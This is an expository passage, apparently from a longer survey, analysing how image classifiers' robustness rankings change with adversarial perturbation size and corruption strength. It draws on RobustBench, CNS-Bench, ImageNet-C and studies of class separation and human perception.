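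A rough calculation shows how large C6's lead over C4 must be beyond 8/255. C6 has at least 66.7% robust accuracy at every size up to 8/255, so its mean distance is at least 0.667 × 8 = 5.3, in units of 1/255. Its index is 87.7%, so the frontier's mean distance is at least 5.3/0.877 = 6.1. The difference of 3.9 percentage points between the two indices then corresponds to a mean distance of at least 0.24. If C4's lead shrinks steadily from 3.4 points at size zero to 1.2 at 8/255, C4 gains about 0.18 in mean distance over C6 in that range. C6 must make up this amount too, so it must gain at least 0.42 beyond 8/255. That would take an average lead of about 5 points from 8/255 to 16/255, or a smaller lead over a longer range.

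The same reasoning applies to C6 and C19, and to C17 and C20. In each pair, the model with lower clean accuracy is behind at 8/255 but ahead on mean distance. A rough linear extrapolation of the shrinking gaps suggests that the three pairs cross at about 11/255 to 15/255, less than twice the reference size.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. On the full test set of 10,000 images, RobustBench lists C4 at 67.7%, C19 at 67.3% and C6 at 66.1%, so C6 is behind there too. The evidence for C17 and C20 is weaker, because their RobustBench scores differ by only about half a percentage point.

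The fourth pair, C1 and C18, crosses almost exactly at the reference size. At 8/255, C1 is ahead by 0.1 points under AutoAttack, while C18 is ahead by 0.3 points under the minimum-norm attacks. C1 has much lower clean accuracy (80.2% against 87.0%) and a larger mean distance.

I2 and I1 are the clearest case on ImageNet. I2 has higher robust accuracy at 4/255 (46.1% against 45.3%) but a lower index (65.9% against 74.1%). RobustBench lists three models from the paper that introduced I2, and all three have higher clean accuracy than I1 and higher robust accuracy at 4/255. I1 therefore probably overtakes I2 just above 4/255 and stays well ahead over a wide range of sizes.

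I3 also drops from first place at 4/255 to fourth by mean distance, behind I9, I10 and I4. At 4/255, its lead over I9 is a negligible 0.1 points, but it leads I4 by 2.8 points. Both models listed from I3's paper have higher clean accuracy than any listed from the other three models' paper. I3 probably also leads I4 on unchanged images, which again suggests that their accuracy curves cross beyond the reference size.

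*Adversarial Frontiers* describes I1 and I3 in a figure caption as the only ℓ∞ pair observed to cross beyond the reference size. The paper's tables indicate at least seven others: C6 with C4 and C19, C17 with C20, I3 with I4, I9 and I10, and I1 with I2. Several of these pairs differ by about a point or less at the reference size, so the caption may reflect a stricter criterion. I1 and I3 are not among the 42 pairs counted above because I3 leads both at 4/255 (54.1% against 45.3%) and on mean distance (75.0% against 74.1%), but I1 overtakes I3 at larger sizes.

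### What the index leaves out

Some objections to the average certified radius do not apply to the index, because a measured distance does not depend on the number of noisy copies and has no cap that varies with the noise level.

The constant classifier is still a problem. It gets a tenth of CIFAR-10 images right. If those images are assigned the largest possible ℓ∞ distance, which is 1, its mean distance is 0.1, or 25.5/255. To match this, C6 would have to keep its 66.7% robust accuracy up to a perturbation size of about 35/255. RobustBench's rule about gradients would exclude a constant classifier, and the index needs a similar rule.

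C6 also has the highest index in ℓ∞, even though it misclassifies 11.3% of the unchanged images, against 7.8% for C4. C4 is probably the better choice for someone who expects attacks of 8/255 or smaller. C6 is better if the expected attacks are, say, 20/255 and such large changes leave the true label intact.

Scionis and colleagues similarly warn that the area under the curve does not show whether a model is more robust to small or to large perturbations, so they advise practitioners to consider which sizes matter for their application. This is sensible, but it brings back the choice of size that the index was meant to avoid.

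The rankings by index barely change between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, and the order is identical in six of the eight combinations of norm and data set. This is good evidence that the search is thorough enough to rank these models, but it doesn't measure sampling error because the images stay the same. C4 and C19 are 0.1 points apart on the index in ℓ∞, as are C12 and C9 in ℓ2, so a different sample of 1,000 images could easily reverse either pair.

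### Rejecting a candidate after 4,000 queries

Suppose a company that cares about ℓ∞ perturbations uses C6, has tested it with 12,000 queries per image, and is considering replacing it with C9. Scionis and colleagues suggest first testing C9 on the same images with only 4,000 queries.

More queries can reveal a smaller misclassifying change but cannot remove one already found, so C9's measured robust accuracy cannot rise as the test continues. After 4,000 queries, its curve is already below C6's at every size. At 8/255, for example, C9 has 36.0% and C6 66.7%. The company can reject C9 and skip the remaining 8,000 queries per image, or eight million for 1,000 images.

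This reasoning treats C6's measured curve as fixed, but a better attack could lower that curve too, so the rejection is not a proof about the true curves. The risk is negligible here because a new attack would have to defeat C6 on another 30.7% of the images to bring it down to C9's level at 8/255, and AutoAttack found only 0.2 points more.

Under this rule, the company would have had to finish the test if C9 had looked better after 4,000 queries, because the remaining 8,000 might have reduced C9's robust accuracy.

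The company could also compare areas. If C9's area after 4,000 queries is already smaller than C6's, further queries cannot give C9 the larger mean distance. But the curves could cross, so C9 might be better at the perturbation sizes that matter.

The index is less suitable for this purpose because a model's index can rise as the test continues. In ℓ0, for example, C9's index rises from 60.8% at 4,000 queries to 64.6% at 12,000. C9's distances cannot have grown, but the frontier's area fell by a larger proportion than C9's did.

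The decision also applies to only one norm. In ℓ2, C6 leads C9 at size 0.5 by 62.7% to 58.9%, but C9 has the higher index, 60.4% against 54.2%. Their curves cross, so a company concerned about ℓ2 perturbations could not reject C9 in this way.

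## Image classifiers under gradual natural changes

Accuracy curves can also cross without an adversarial attack. For example, one classifier may recognise animals better in light snowfall while another does better in heavy snowfall. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with generated pictures in which snow, fog or a painter's style grows stronger in steps.

### How the benchmark grades a change

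The pictures come from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits a text prompt remains. Adding "in heavy snow" to the prompt can only switch the snow on or off, and it often rearranges the rest of the picture. Dünkel and colleagues therefore trained a "slider" for each class and each kind of change. A slider is a small set of extra weights that moves the model's output from, say, a red fox towards a red fox in heavy snow. They add it to the model at a chosen strength s:

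weights used = original weights + s × slider weights.

The strengths are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The six pictures in each series start from the same noise, and the slider stays off for the first quarter of the steps, so the fox roughly keeps its shape and position as the snow builds up.

The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 kinds of change. Eight are styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are conditions such as snow, fog and sandstorm. With 50 random starts for each combination, the benchmark contains 420,000 pictures.

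A strong slider can alter a picture so much that it no longer shows the object. Dünkel and colleagues checked how often this happened for snow and cartoon style, using series whose first picture was recognisable. People labelled the difficult cases. At strength 1, 98% of the pictures still showed the class, but at strength 2.5 only 71% did. An automatic filter removes pictures that no longer show the class, because it would be unfair to count them as classifier errors.

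The filter uses two networks trained without ImageNet's class labels: CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. Two of the filter's four tests use CLIP to compare the picture with a description of the class, with and without the change. The other two compare the picture with its unchanged version, one using CLIP's features and the other DINOv2's. The filter removes any picture that fails at least two tests. On the labelled pictures, it removed 88% of those that no longer showed the class and 12% of those that did. A simpler filter based only on CLIP's text comparison removed 90% and 36%, respectively. The final benchmark has 32,028 pictures at each strength.

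### Which classifiers change places

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers, including convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt), vision transformers (ViT and DeiT3) and VMamba, which belongs to a newer family called state-space models. The supplement to *CNS-Bench* (2025) lists their accuracy at each strength, averaged over the 14 changes. The table shows six of the classifiers.

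| Accuracy at strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 92% | 92% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 77% |
| DeiT3-L | 91% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 90% | 90% | 89% | 86% | 82% | 75% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

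CLIP ranks last at the lowest strength and first at the highest. It overtakes ResNet-50 between strengths 1 and 1.5, and ConvNeXt-T, ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-L between 1.5 and 2. It goes from 5 points behind ConvNeXt-T to 4 points ahead. DeiT3-L passes ConvNeXt-T at about 1.5 and ConvNeXt-B at about 2, though its final lead over ConvNeXt-B is one point in rounded figures.

In 162 of the 820 pairs (20%) among 41 of the listed classifiers, the classifier that is more accurate at strength 0 is less accurate at strength 2.5. The count excludes a fine-tuned DINOv1 network, whose printed accuracy at strength 2.5 contradicts its printed drop in accuracy.

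Dünkel and colleagues rank classifiers by the drop in accuracy from strength 0, and they use the painting style as their main example. Of five classifiers with similar numbers of parameters, ViT-B/16 without the extra pretraining does best at low strengths and worst at high ones. For the cartoon style, the order is the same at every strength.

However, the ranking of classifiers by accuracy drop can reverse without their ranking by accuracy reversing. A classifier that falls from 87% to 86% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 93% to 91%, but it is still less accurate. Averaged over all the changes, this ViT has the lowest accuracy of the five classifiers at every strength.

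The rule for separating ranks is also lenient, since two classifiers get different ranks whenever their one-standard-error intervals do not overlap. With independent samples, two equally good classifiers would get different ranks by chance about 16% of the time. Testing them on the same pictures makes this less likely, and the supplement's error bars suggest that some of the rank changes are real.

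### The strength at which a classifier first fails

For each series of pictures X(s) of class c, Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point of a classifier f as

failure point = smallest s at which f(X(s)) ≠ c.

The failure point resembles the minimum adversarial distance, but it is measured along a single path from the original picture, not by searching in every direction. The share of series with a failure point at or below s is therefore the robust error against an adversary who can only choose the amount of snow, up to s. The measurement covers only the six strengths, so it misses any failure that occurs only between two of them.

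Failure points show where a classifier loses accuracy. For snow, they gradually become more frequent as the strength increases, while for cartoon style, most occur at a strength of around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start predicting "comic book", one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at that strength. If so, part of the sudden loss comes from the labels, since a cartoon fox could reasonably be classed as a fox or a comic book. For painting style, DeiT3's failures increase gradually with strength, whereas ConvNeXt's jump at 1.5.

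### Strength is not a perturbation size

Robust error depends on the worst allowed change to each input, whereas CNS-Bench averages accuracy over the images the diffusion model produced. CNS-Bench therefore needs no search for the worst change, and a weak attack cannot distort its result. But its average accuracy does not measure worst-case performance. A classifier with 80% accuracy in heavy snow may have no robust accuracy against a deliberate change too faint to see.

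Unlike robust accuracy, this accuracy can also rise as the change gets stronger, because a classifier can get a picture wrong at strength 1 and right at strength 1.5. CLIP's average accuracy, for example, rises from 87% to 88% between strengths 0 and 0.5. On a robustness curve, such a rise would be a sign of a faulty attack.

Raising the strength of a change does not always make the change in the picture larger. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely each picture matched the intended change, and raising the strength by 0.5 increased the match in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the change in 24% of the pictures at strength 1, 49% at 1.5 and 84% at 2.5.

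Different kinds of change also have no common unit of strength. Snow at 1.5 and cartoon style at 1.5 share only the multiplier. As a result, the classifier that leads on average can change with strength even if the leader stays the same for each kind of change. Suppose A leads B in snow by 4 points at strengths 1 and 2, while B leads A in cartoon style by 2 points at strength 1 and 6 at strength 2. On average, A is 1 point ahead at strength 1 and 1 point behind at strength 2. Rescaling the cartoon slider could shift the strength at which the average lead changes, or remove the change entirely.

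Comparisons with strength 0 are safer, because the sliders have no effect there and every kind of change starts from the same pool of pictures. If A leads at strength 0 for every kind of change and B leads on average at strength 2.5, the order must reverse for at least one kind of change.

Matching strengths to real weather is difficult too. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten kinds of object, then tested it on generated weather and on real photographs from the OOD-CV data set. On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed near 95% up to strength 1.5 and then began to fall. On real photographs it was 70.3% in snow and 62.5% in fog (with only 24 photographs), both lower than on the generated pictures even at strength 3. They attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as poor image quality. Whatever the cause, a crossing at strength 2 does not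 correspond to any known depth of snow.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale based on how much of an image people can still perceive, from the original to complete distortion. Such a scale would give different kinds of change a common unit, which slider strength does not.

### What an average over five severity levels hides

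Researchers tested classifiers on images with graded damage well before CNS-Bench. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure performance under common corruptions instead of worst-case ones. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and fog, to the ImageNet validation photographs at five severity levels. The validation set has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes (*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, 2020), so each combination of corruption and severity has 50,000 test images and sampling error is small.

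The usual score combines the levels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a forerunner of the ImageNet-C paper, defines it for each corruption as

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's errors at levels 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's errors at levels 1 to 5),

and then averages over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet is an older network that serves as a baseline. Its errors are the same for every classifier in the comparison, so within one corruption the score ranks classifiers by their plain average error. The division matters only when scores for different corruptions are combined, because it keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating.

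Two classifiers with the same score can behave very differently.

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of A | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Error of B | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 40% |

A is better at the first three levels and B at the last two. Their average errors depend on which levels are included. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. Without that level, A's average error is 31% and B's is 38%. The levels are also not equivalent across corruptions. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly reduces CLIP's accuracy from level 3, but shot noise (another kind of random speckle) does so only from level 4.

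A second version of the score subtracts each classifier's error on unchanged images, so it measures how much error the corruption adds. The two versions can rank classifiers differently. On the CNS-Bench images, ConvNeXt-T has a lower corruption error than CLIP ViT-B/16 (0.393 against 0.420) but a much higher relative corruption error (0.809 against 0.230). Neither score shows that the ranking of the two classifiers reverses between strengths 1.5 and 2.

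Dünkel and colleagues ask researchers to report accuracy at each strength for this reason, yet one of their own main findings depends on the choice of average. They conclude that VMamba is more robust than transformers and convolutional networks because its relative error is 0.574, compared with 0.610 for DeiT3-B and 0.686 for ConvNeXt-B. But ConvNeXt-B has the lowest ordinary corruption error of the three at 0.359, followed by VMamba at 0.371 and DeiT3-B at 0.396.

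### Could the generated pictures cause the reversals?

Pictures that no longer show their class are probably a minor problem. People who checked 300 pictures from the filtered benchmark rejected three. Such pictures can distort the gap between two classifiers by no more than their share of the test set. If all of them were at strength 2.5, they would make up about 6% of the pictures at that strength, enough to explain CLIP's 4-point lead over ConvNeXt-T. But CLIP would also have to be marked right, and ConvNeXt-T wrong, on nearly all of them.

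The filter is a more serious concern because it keeps pictures in which CLIP and DINOv2 still detect the class, and the benchmark then tests classifiers built on those networks. Of the 162 reversed pairs, 136 include at least one such classifier. In 123 of these, the other classifier uses neither network, and the one built on CLIP or DINOv2 always gains as the change grows stronger. Better pretraining could produce the same pattern, so this does not prove that the filter is responsible.

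If the filter removed 12% of the valid pictures at strength 2.5, ConvNeXt-T would need to be roughly 29 points more accurate than CLIP on the removed pictures to cancel CLIP's lead. An advantage that large seems unlikely. But the benchmark keeps fewer than half of the pictures generated at each strength, and many of the missing ones may have been valid. If the filter removed as many valid pictures as it kept, an advantage of about 4 points on the removed ones would be enough.

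Another reason for doubt is that the benchmark's unchanged pictures rank classifiers differently than real photographs do. Dünkel and colleagues adjusted the diffusion model's prompts to imitate ImageNet, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures from 68% to 74% before filtering, but large differences remain. ResNet-152 has 81.7% accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs and ResNet-18 has 71.5%, but on the unchanged pictures they have 89% and 90%.

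For CLIP ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the gap at the start is 5 points on generated pictures and 14 on real photographs. CLIP gains 9 points on ConvNeXt-T between strengths 0 and 2.5. If it gained the same amount on real photographs, it would still be 5 points behind at the end and the curves would not cross. (The validation figures cover all 1,000 classes and the benchmark only 100, so the comparison is approximate.)

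Most of the 26 reversals that do not involve CLIP or DINOv2 look doubtful for a similar reason. The supplement gives validation accuracies for both classifiers in 20 of them, and in 17 of those 20, the classifier that overtakes on the generated pictures was already more accurate on real photographs. For example, DeiT3-L starts 1 point behind the smaller DeiT3-S on the generated pictures and finishes 3 points ahead, but it already leads by 84.6% to 81.3% on unaltered real photographs. Only two pairs start in the same order on both kinds of picture. In the clearer one, ResNet-50 goes from 1 point ahead of the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k to 3 points behind.

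In an experiment with ImageNet-C, Dünkel and colleagues reduced the contrast of real photographs in seven steps and tested three sizes of ConvNeXt and four of DeiT3. The order of these networks again changed with the severity of the corruption. This experiment used neither the diffusion model nor the CLIP-based filter, so neither can explain the result. However, they ranked the networks by drop in accuracy, so the accuracy curves themselves may cross less often.

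## How far apart the classes lie, and which sizes are worth comparing

When two robustness curves cross, comparing the classifiers requires deciding which perturbation sizes matter. The distances between classes in the data can rule out some sizes. Risse and colleagues measured the distance from each input in six data sets to the nearest input of another class, after scaling all values to between 0 and 1 and removing duplicates and corrupted inputs. The table gives the smallest such distance in each data set, D, and D/2.

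| Data set | D in ℓ∞ | D/2 | D in ℓ2 | D/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) | 3.61 | 1.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) | 5.24 | 2.62 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (9/255) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Human activity (sensor readings) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

At perturbation sizes of D/2 or more, every classifier fails on at least one of the two closest inputs from different classes. The midpoint between them is D/2 from each, and whatever label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for at least one of the two. An adversary can move that input to the midpoint. Below D/2, the nearest-class rule described earlier makes no errors on the measured sample, so D/2 is the exact limit for that sample.

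A perturbation size that is usual for one data set can be too large for another. The traffic-sign images have the same format as those in CIFAR-10, but 8/255 is only just below their limit in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, the reference size for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is above the traffic-sign limit of 0.45. For MNIST, the ℓ∞ limit of 0.44 adds little, since it is close to 0.5, where an adversary can turn any image grey.

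### What happens at D

According to Risse and colleagues, accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 must trade off once the perturbation size reaches about 0.25, which is close to D rather than D/2. They reason that an adversary can then turn an input of one class into an input of another. This size is too large as a limit on perfect robustness, which ends at D/2, but it is about right for a trade-off with clean accuracy.

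At perturbation sizes between D/2 and D, a classifier can label both unchanged inputs correctly and still be robust on one of them, by placing its boundary right beside the other. No classifier can be robust on both. At D, the adversary can replace each input with the other, so a classifier that labels both unchanged inputs correctly gets both wrong under attack, while one that gives both the same label gets only one wrong. From D onwards, labelling both unchanged inputs correctly therefore increases robust error.

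The same holds for a whole sample. If a classifier mislabels an unchanged input and ε is below D, correcting the label at that point alone cannot make any safe input of another class vulnerable, because none lies within ε of it.

### One close pair or many

The closest pair sets the limit, and it may be very unusual. In a sample of 10,000 images, one such pair forces a robust error of only 0.01%. The most isolated CIFAR-10 image that Risse and colleagues measured is 0.70 from the nearest image of another class, compared with 0.27 for the closest pair.

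D also shrinks as the sample grows, since a larger sample contains more pairs. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the full training sets, Yang and colleagues found smallest distances of 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, which lower the limits to 0.37 and 27/255. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they found one image that appears twice with different labels. D is therefore zero for SVHN, and every classifier gets one of the two copies wrong even without an adversary. After they removed three of the 73,257 training images, D rose to 0.094, which gives a limit of 12/255.

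A more useful calculation counts how many errors are unavoidable at each size. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, do this for two equally common classes. With n inputs in each class, the method is to form as many pairs as possible from opposite classes, at most 2ε apart, using each input only once. If the largest possible number of pairs is m, then

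lowest possible robust error at ε = m / (2n).

With 5,000 images in each class and 500 such pairs, every classifier has a robust error of at least 5%, and some classifier achieves exactly that. Each image can count in only one pair, because if one odd image lies close to a hundred images of the other class, a classifier can get the odd one wrong and still be robust on the hundred.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest using this floor to judge whether a perturbation size is large or small for a given data set. They compared the floor with the error of trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the gap widened as the perturbation size increased, most of all for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues note that such floors are zero at the sizes researchers usually test, so overlap between the classes cannot explain the networks' robust error at those sizes.

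A size just below D/2 may still be an unreasonable target. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a linear boundary can separate with a margin of exactly r. For some distributions, learning to resist perturbations of size r takes a number of examples proportional to the number of input values, even where an accurate classifier is easier to learn. If the margin is somewhat larger than r, the number of examples need not grow with the number of input values.

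### Changes that alter the true class

Distances between images in a data set overestimate the safe range of perturbation sizes, because an altered image can show a different object without resembling any image in the set. Robust error treats the original label as correct after every allowed change, so if the adversary turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" is wrongly counted as correct.

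*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested how often this can happen on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to resemble that image, keeping the change within a given ℓ∞ size. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

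| Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| New label, altered by the program | 21% | 37% |
| New label, altered by hand | 26% | 88% |

The perturbation size usually used for MNIST, 0.3, is below both estimates of D/2, yet people saw a different digit in at least a fifth of the altered images.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at size 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at that size, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The certificate's proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong label for many of these images.

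The ranking of classifiers can also reverse. One defended model, Binary-ABS, had 60% robust accuracy at size 0.4 against ordinary attacks. On the program's images that people had relabelled, it agreed with the new labels 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the difference is large. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks adversarially at sizes from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training size rose. Even networks trained at sizes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one, so choosing a small size does not remove the problem entirely.

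This changes how to read one of the largest reversals described earlier. The MNIST network that Ding and colleagues trained at 0.4 had 77.5% robust accuracy at that size, 77 points more than the one trained at 0.3. But if a person can turn 88% of digits into other digits within that size, and the network keeps its original answer on 77.5% of digits whatever the change, both must be true of at least 65% of digits. The network is counted as correct on those digits even though it misclassifies an altered image that people read as a different digit. The estimate is rough because the 88% comes from 50 images, but a lead at 0.4 is clearly poor evidence of a better classifier.

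There is less evidence for colour images. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

Even 8/255 may be too large for some CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network with 74% robust accuracy at that size and showed people the attacked images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90%. RobustBench's condition that no allowed perturbation should change the true class therefore seems to fail for some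 images at its reference size. The leading models on that benchmark are often within a percentage point of each other, and part of such a lead could come from predicting the original label on images it no longer fits.

No single upper limit on perturbation size suits every image and every kind of change. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which an ℓ2 change of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. A limit low enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the harmless noise. They also prove that avoiding this problem with a distance that always places images of the same class closer than images of another class is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

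### The case for a single size

Sometimes the threat determines which perturbation size matters. Suppose a lender knows that applicants can misstate each figure on a form by up to 5% before an audit catches them. The lender should compare models by their robust error at 5%. Doing better at 10%, or on average over many sizes, is no advantage. The best classifier can change with the perturbation size, as it did for the bell-shaped classes described earlier, so a classifier chosen to do well across several sizes can do worse at the one that matters.

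Even this lender needs a second point on the curve, because most applicants are honest. Yang and colleagues make the same remark about self-driving cars, which mostly meet ordinary street signs. If a share a of inputs comes from an adversary with perturbation size ε, then

expected error = (1 − a) × clean error + a × robust error at ε.

The second term can matter less than a benchmark ranking suggests. Of the CIFAR-10 networks that Ding and colleagues trained at fixed sizes, the one trained at 12/255 had the highest robust accuracy at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 came second, 1.7 points lower, but was 7.2 points more accurate on unchanged images. The network trained at 12/255 therefore has the lower expected error only if a is above 7.2/(7.2 + 1.7), or 81%. If attacks are less frequent than that, the network trained at 8/255 has the lower expected error.

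The larger difficulty is that few attackers have a known limit. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, point out that real attackers are not confined to small changes in one norm and that they change over time. Online advertisers, for example, alter their advertisements to get past blockers trained on earlier ones. *Position* (2024) adds that when a defence resists one attack, researchers know little about which other types of attack it will resist.

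A small error in the assumed size can also change the answer, as it did for the averaging classifier with a million weak features. If the lender assumes 5% but the size could be anywhere from 4% to 7%, the lender should test both ends. By the earlier rule for two tested sizes, a classifier whose robust error at 7% is lower than its rival's at 4% has the lower robust error at every size in between. If neither classifier meets this condition, the lender needs to test more sizes.

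Checking a second perturbation size is useful even when the aim is not to rank models. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) draws its main conclusions from networks trained at 4/255, then repeats the comparison at 8/255. The robust networks lost a little more accuracy, but the trends were the same.

### Choosing a range

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) says that researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each data set, and proposes choosing them from a target attack success rate instead. A target of 50%, for example, means choosing the size at which the adversary breaks half of the classifier's correct predictions.

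This makes sizes comparable between data sets of different difficulty, but the result depends on the classifier. Linear interpolation between the tested sizes puts the 50% point at about 6.6/255 for the network that Ding and colleagues trained at 4/255, and at about 13.4/255 for the one they trained at 20/255. A researcher comparing the two networks would still have to choose one of these sizes or use the range between them.

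Kang and colleagues choose a range of perturbation sizes. The lower end is the largest size at which an adversarially trained network is still about as accurate as an ordinary network is on unchanged images, which on a 100-class subset of ImageNet means within 3 points of 87%. Smaller perturbations are too weak to reveal much. The upper end is the smallest size that either reduces the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy to below 25% or produces images that confuse people.

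Within the range they double the size at each step. In ℓ∞ this gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, in units of 1/255. For other kinds of attack, such as artificial fog or warping, they pick six sizes at which adversarial training achieves accuracies as close as possible to those in ℓ∞. This calibration gives different attacks a roughly common scale. The score for one attack is then

A model's score is 100 times the sum of its robust accuracies at the six sizes, divided by the sum of the best robust accuracies that adversarial training achieved at those sizes.

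For a single attack, this score ranks models by their plain average over the six sizes. Because each size is double the last, half of them are at or below 4/255. An average over evenly spaced sizes up to 32/255 would put far more weight on large perturbations. The largest size in the CIFAR-10 version is 32/255 in ℓ∞, which is beyond the 25/255 at which people were reliably fooled, so leaving it out would be safer.

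Comparing classifiers over a sensible range of sizes in one norm can still mislead if the norm is the wrong one. Kang and colleagues trained ImageNet networks against ℓ∞ perturbations of six sizes, and the network trained at 16/255 had the best ℓ∞ score, 89.1. Against six other kinds of attack, it averaged 37.5, while the network trained at 4/255 averaged 42.3.

### Two weightings and two winners

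Once the range is fixed, the sizes within it still need weights. These have a direct meaning. If the attacker's perturbation size is εₖ with probability wₖ, then

expected robust accuracy = Σ wₖ × robust accuracy(εₖ).

A weighted average of accuracy over perturbation sizes is the accuracy to expect if the weights match how often attackers use each size. The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues, for example, weights every size it covers equally, whether or not anyone expects attacks of that size.

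Changing the weights on perturbation sizes can change which of two classifiers ranks higher only if their robust error curves cross. For example, KW did better than MMR-Universal at all three sizes that Risse and colleagues tested, so no weighting of those sizes can put MMR-Universal ahead.

The robust error curves do cross for two of the CIFAR-10 networks from Ding and colleagues, trained at 8/255 and 16/255. The lower two rows of the table give two possible sets of weights.

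| Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, trained at 8/255 | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 4.7% |
| Robust accuracy, trained at 16/255 | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 13.4% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weights proportional to 1/ε | 43.8% | 21.9% | 14.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |

Equal weights suit someone who knows only that attacks will not exceed 20/255. With these weights, the network trained at 16/255 scores higher, 34.8% to 31.6%. Weights proportional to 1/ε suit someone who thinks an attack between 4/255 and 8/255 is as likely as one between 8/255 and 16/255, perhaps because larger changes are easier to notice. With those weights, the network trained at 8/255 scores higher, 45.5% to 44.1%.

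The choice of test sizes, including the upper limit, can affect the comparison just as the weights can. A plain average over 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, which follows the doubling rule of Kang and colleagues, puts the two networks almost level, with 42.2% for the one trained at 8/255 and 42.3% for the other. If testing stops at 12/255 because larger changes might alter the true class, the first network leads again with equal weights, by 46.9% to 45.9%.

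The gaps at each size explain all four results. The network trained at 8/255 is 9.7 points ahead at 4/255, almost level at 8/255, and 7.0 to 10.4 points behind at the larger sizes. As a rough rule, it is the better choice if an attack near 4/255 is more likely than one of 12/255 or above.
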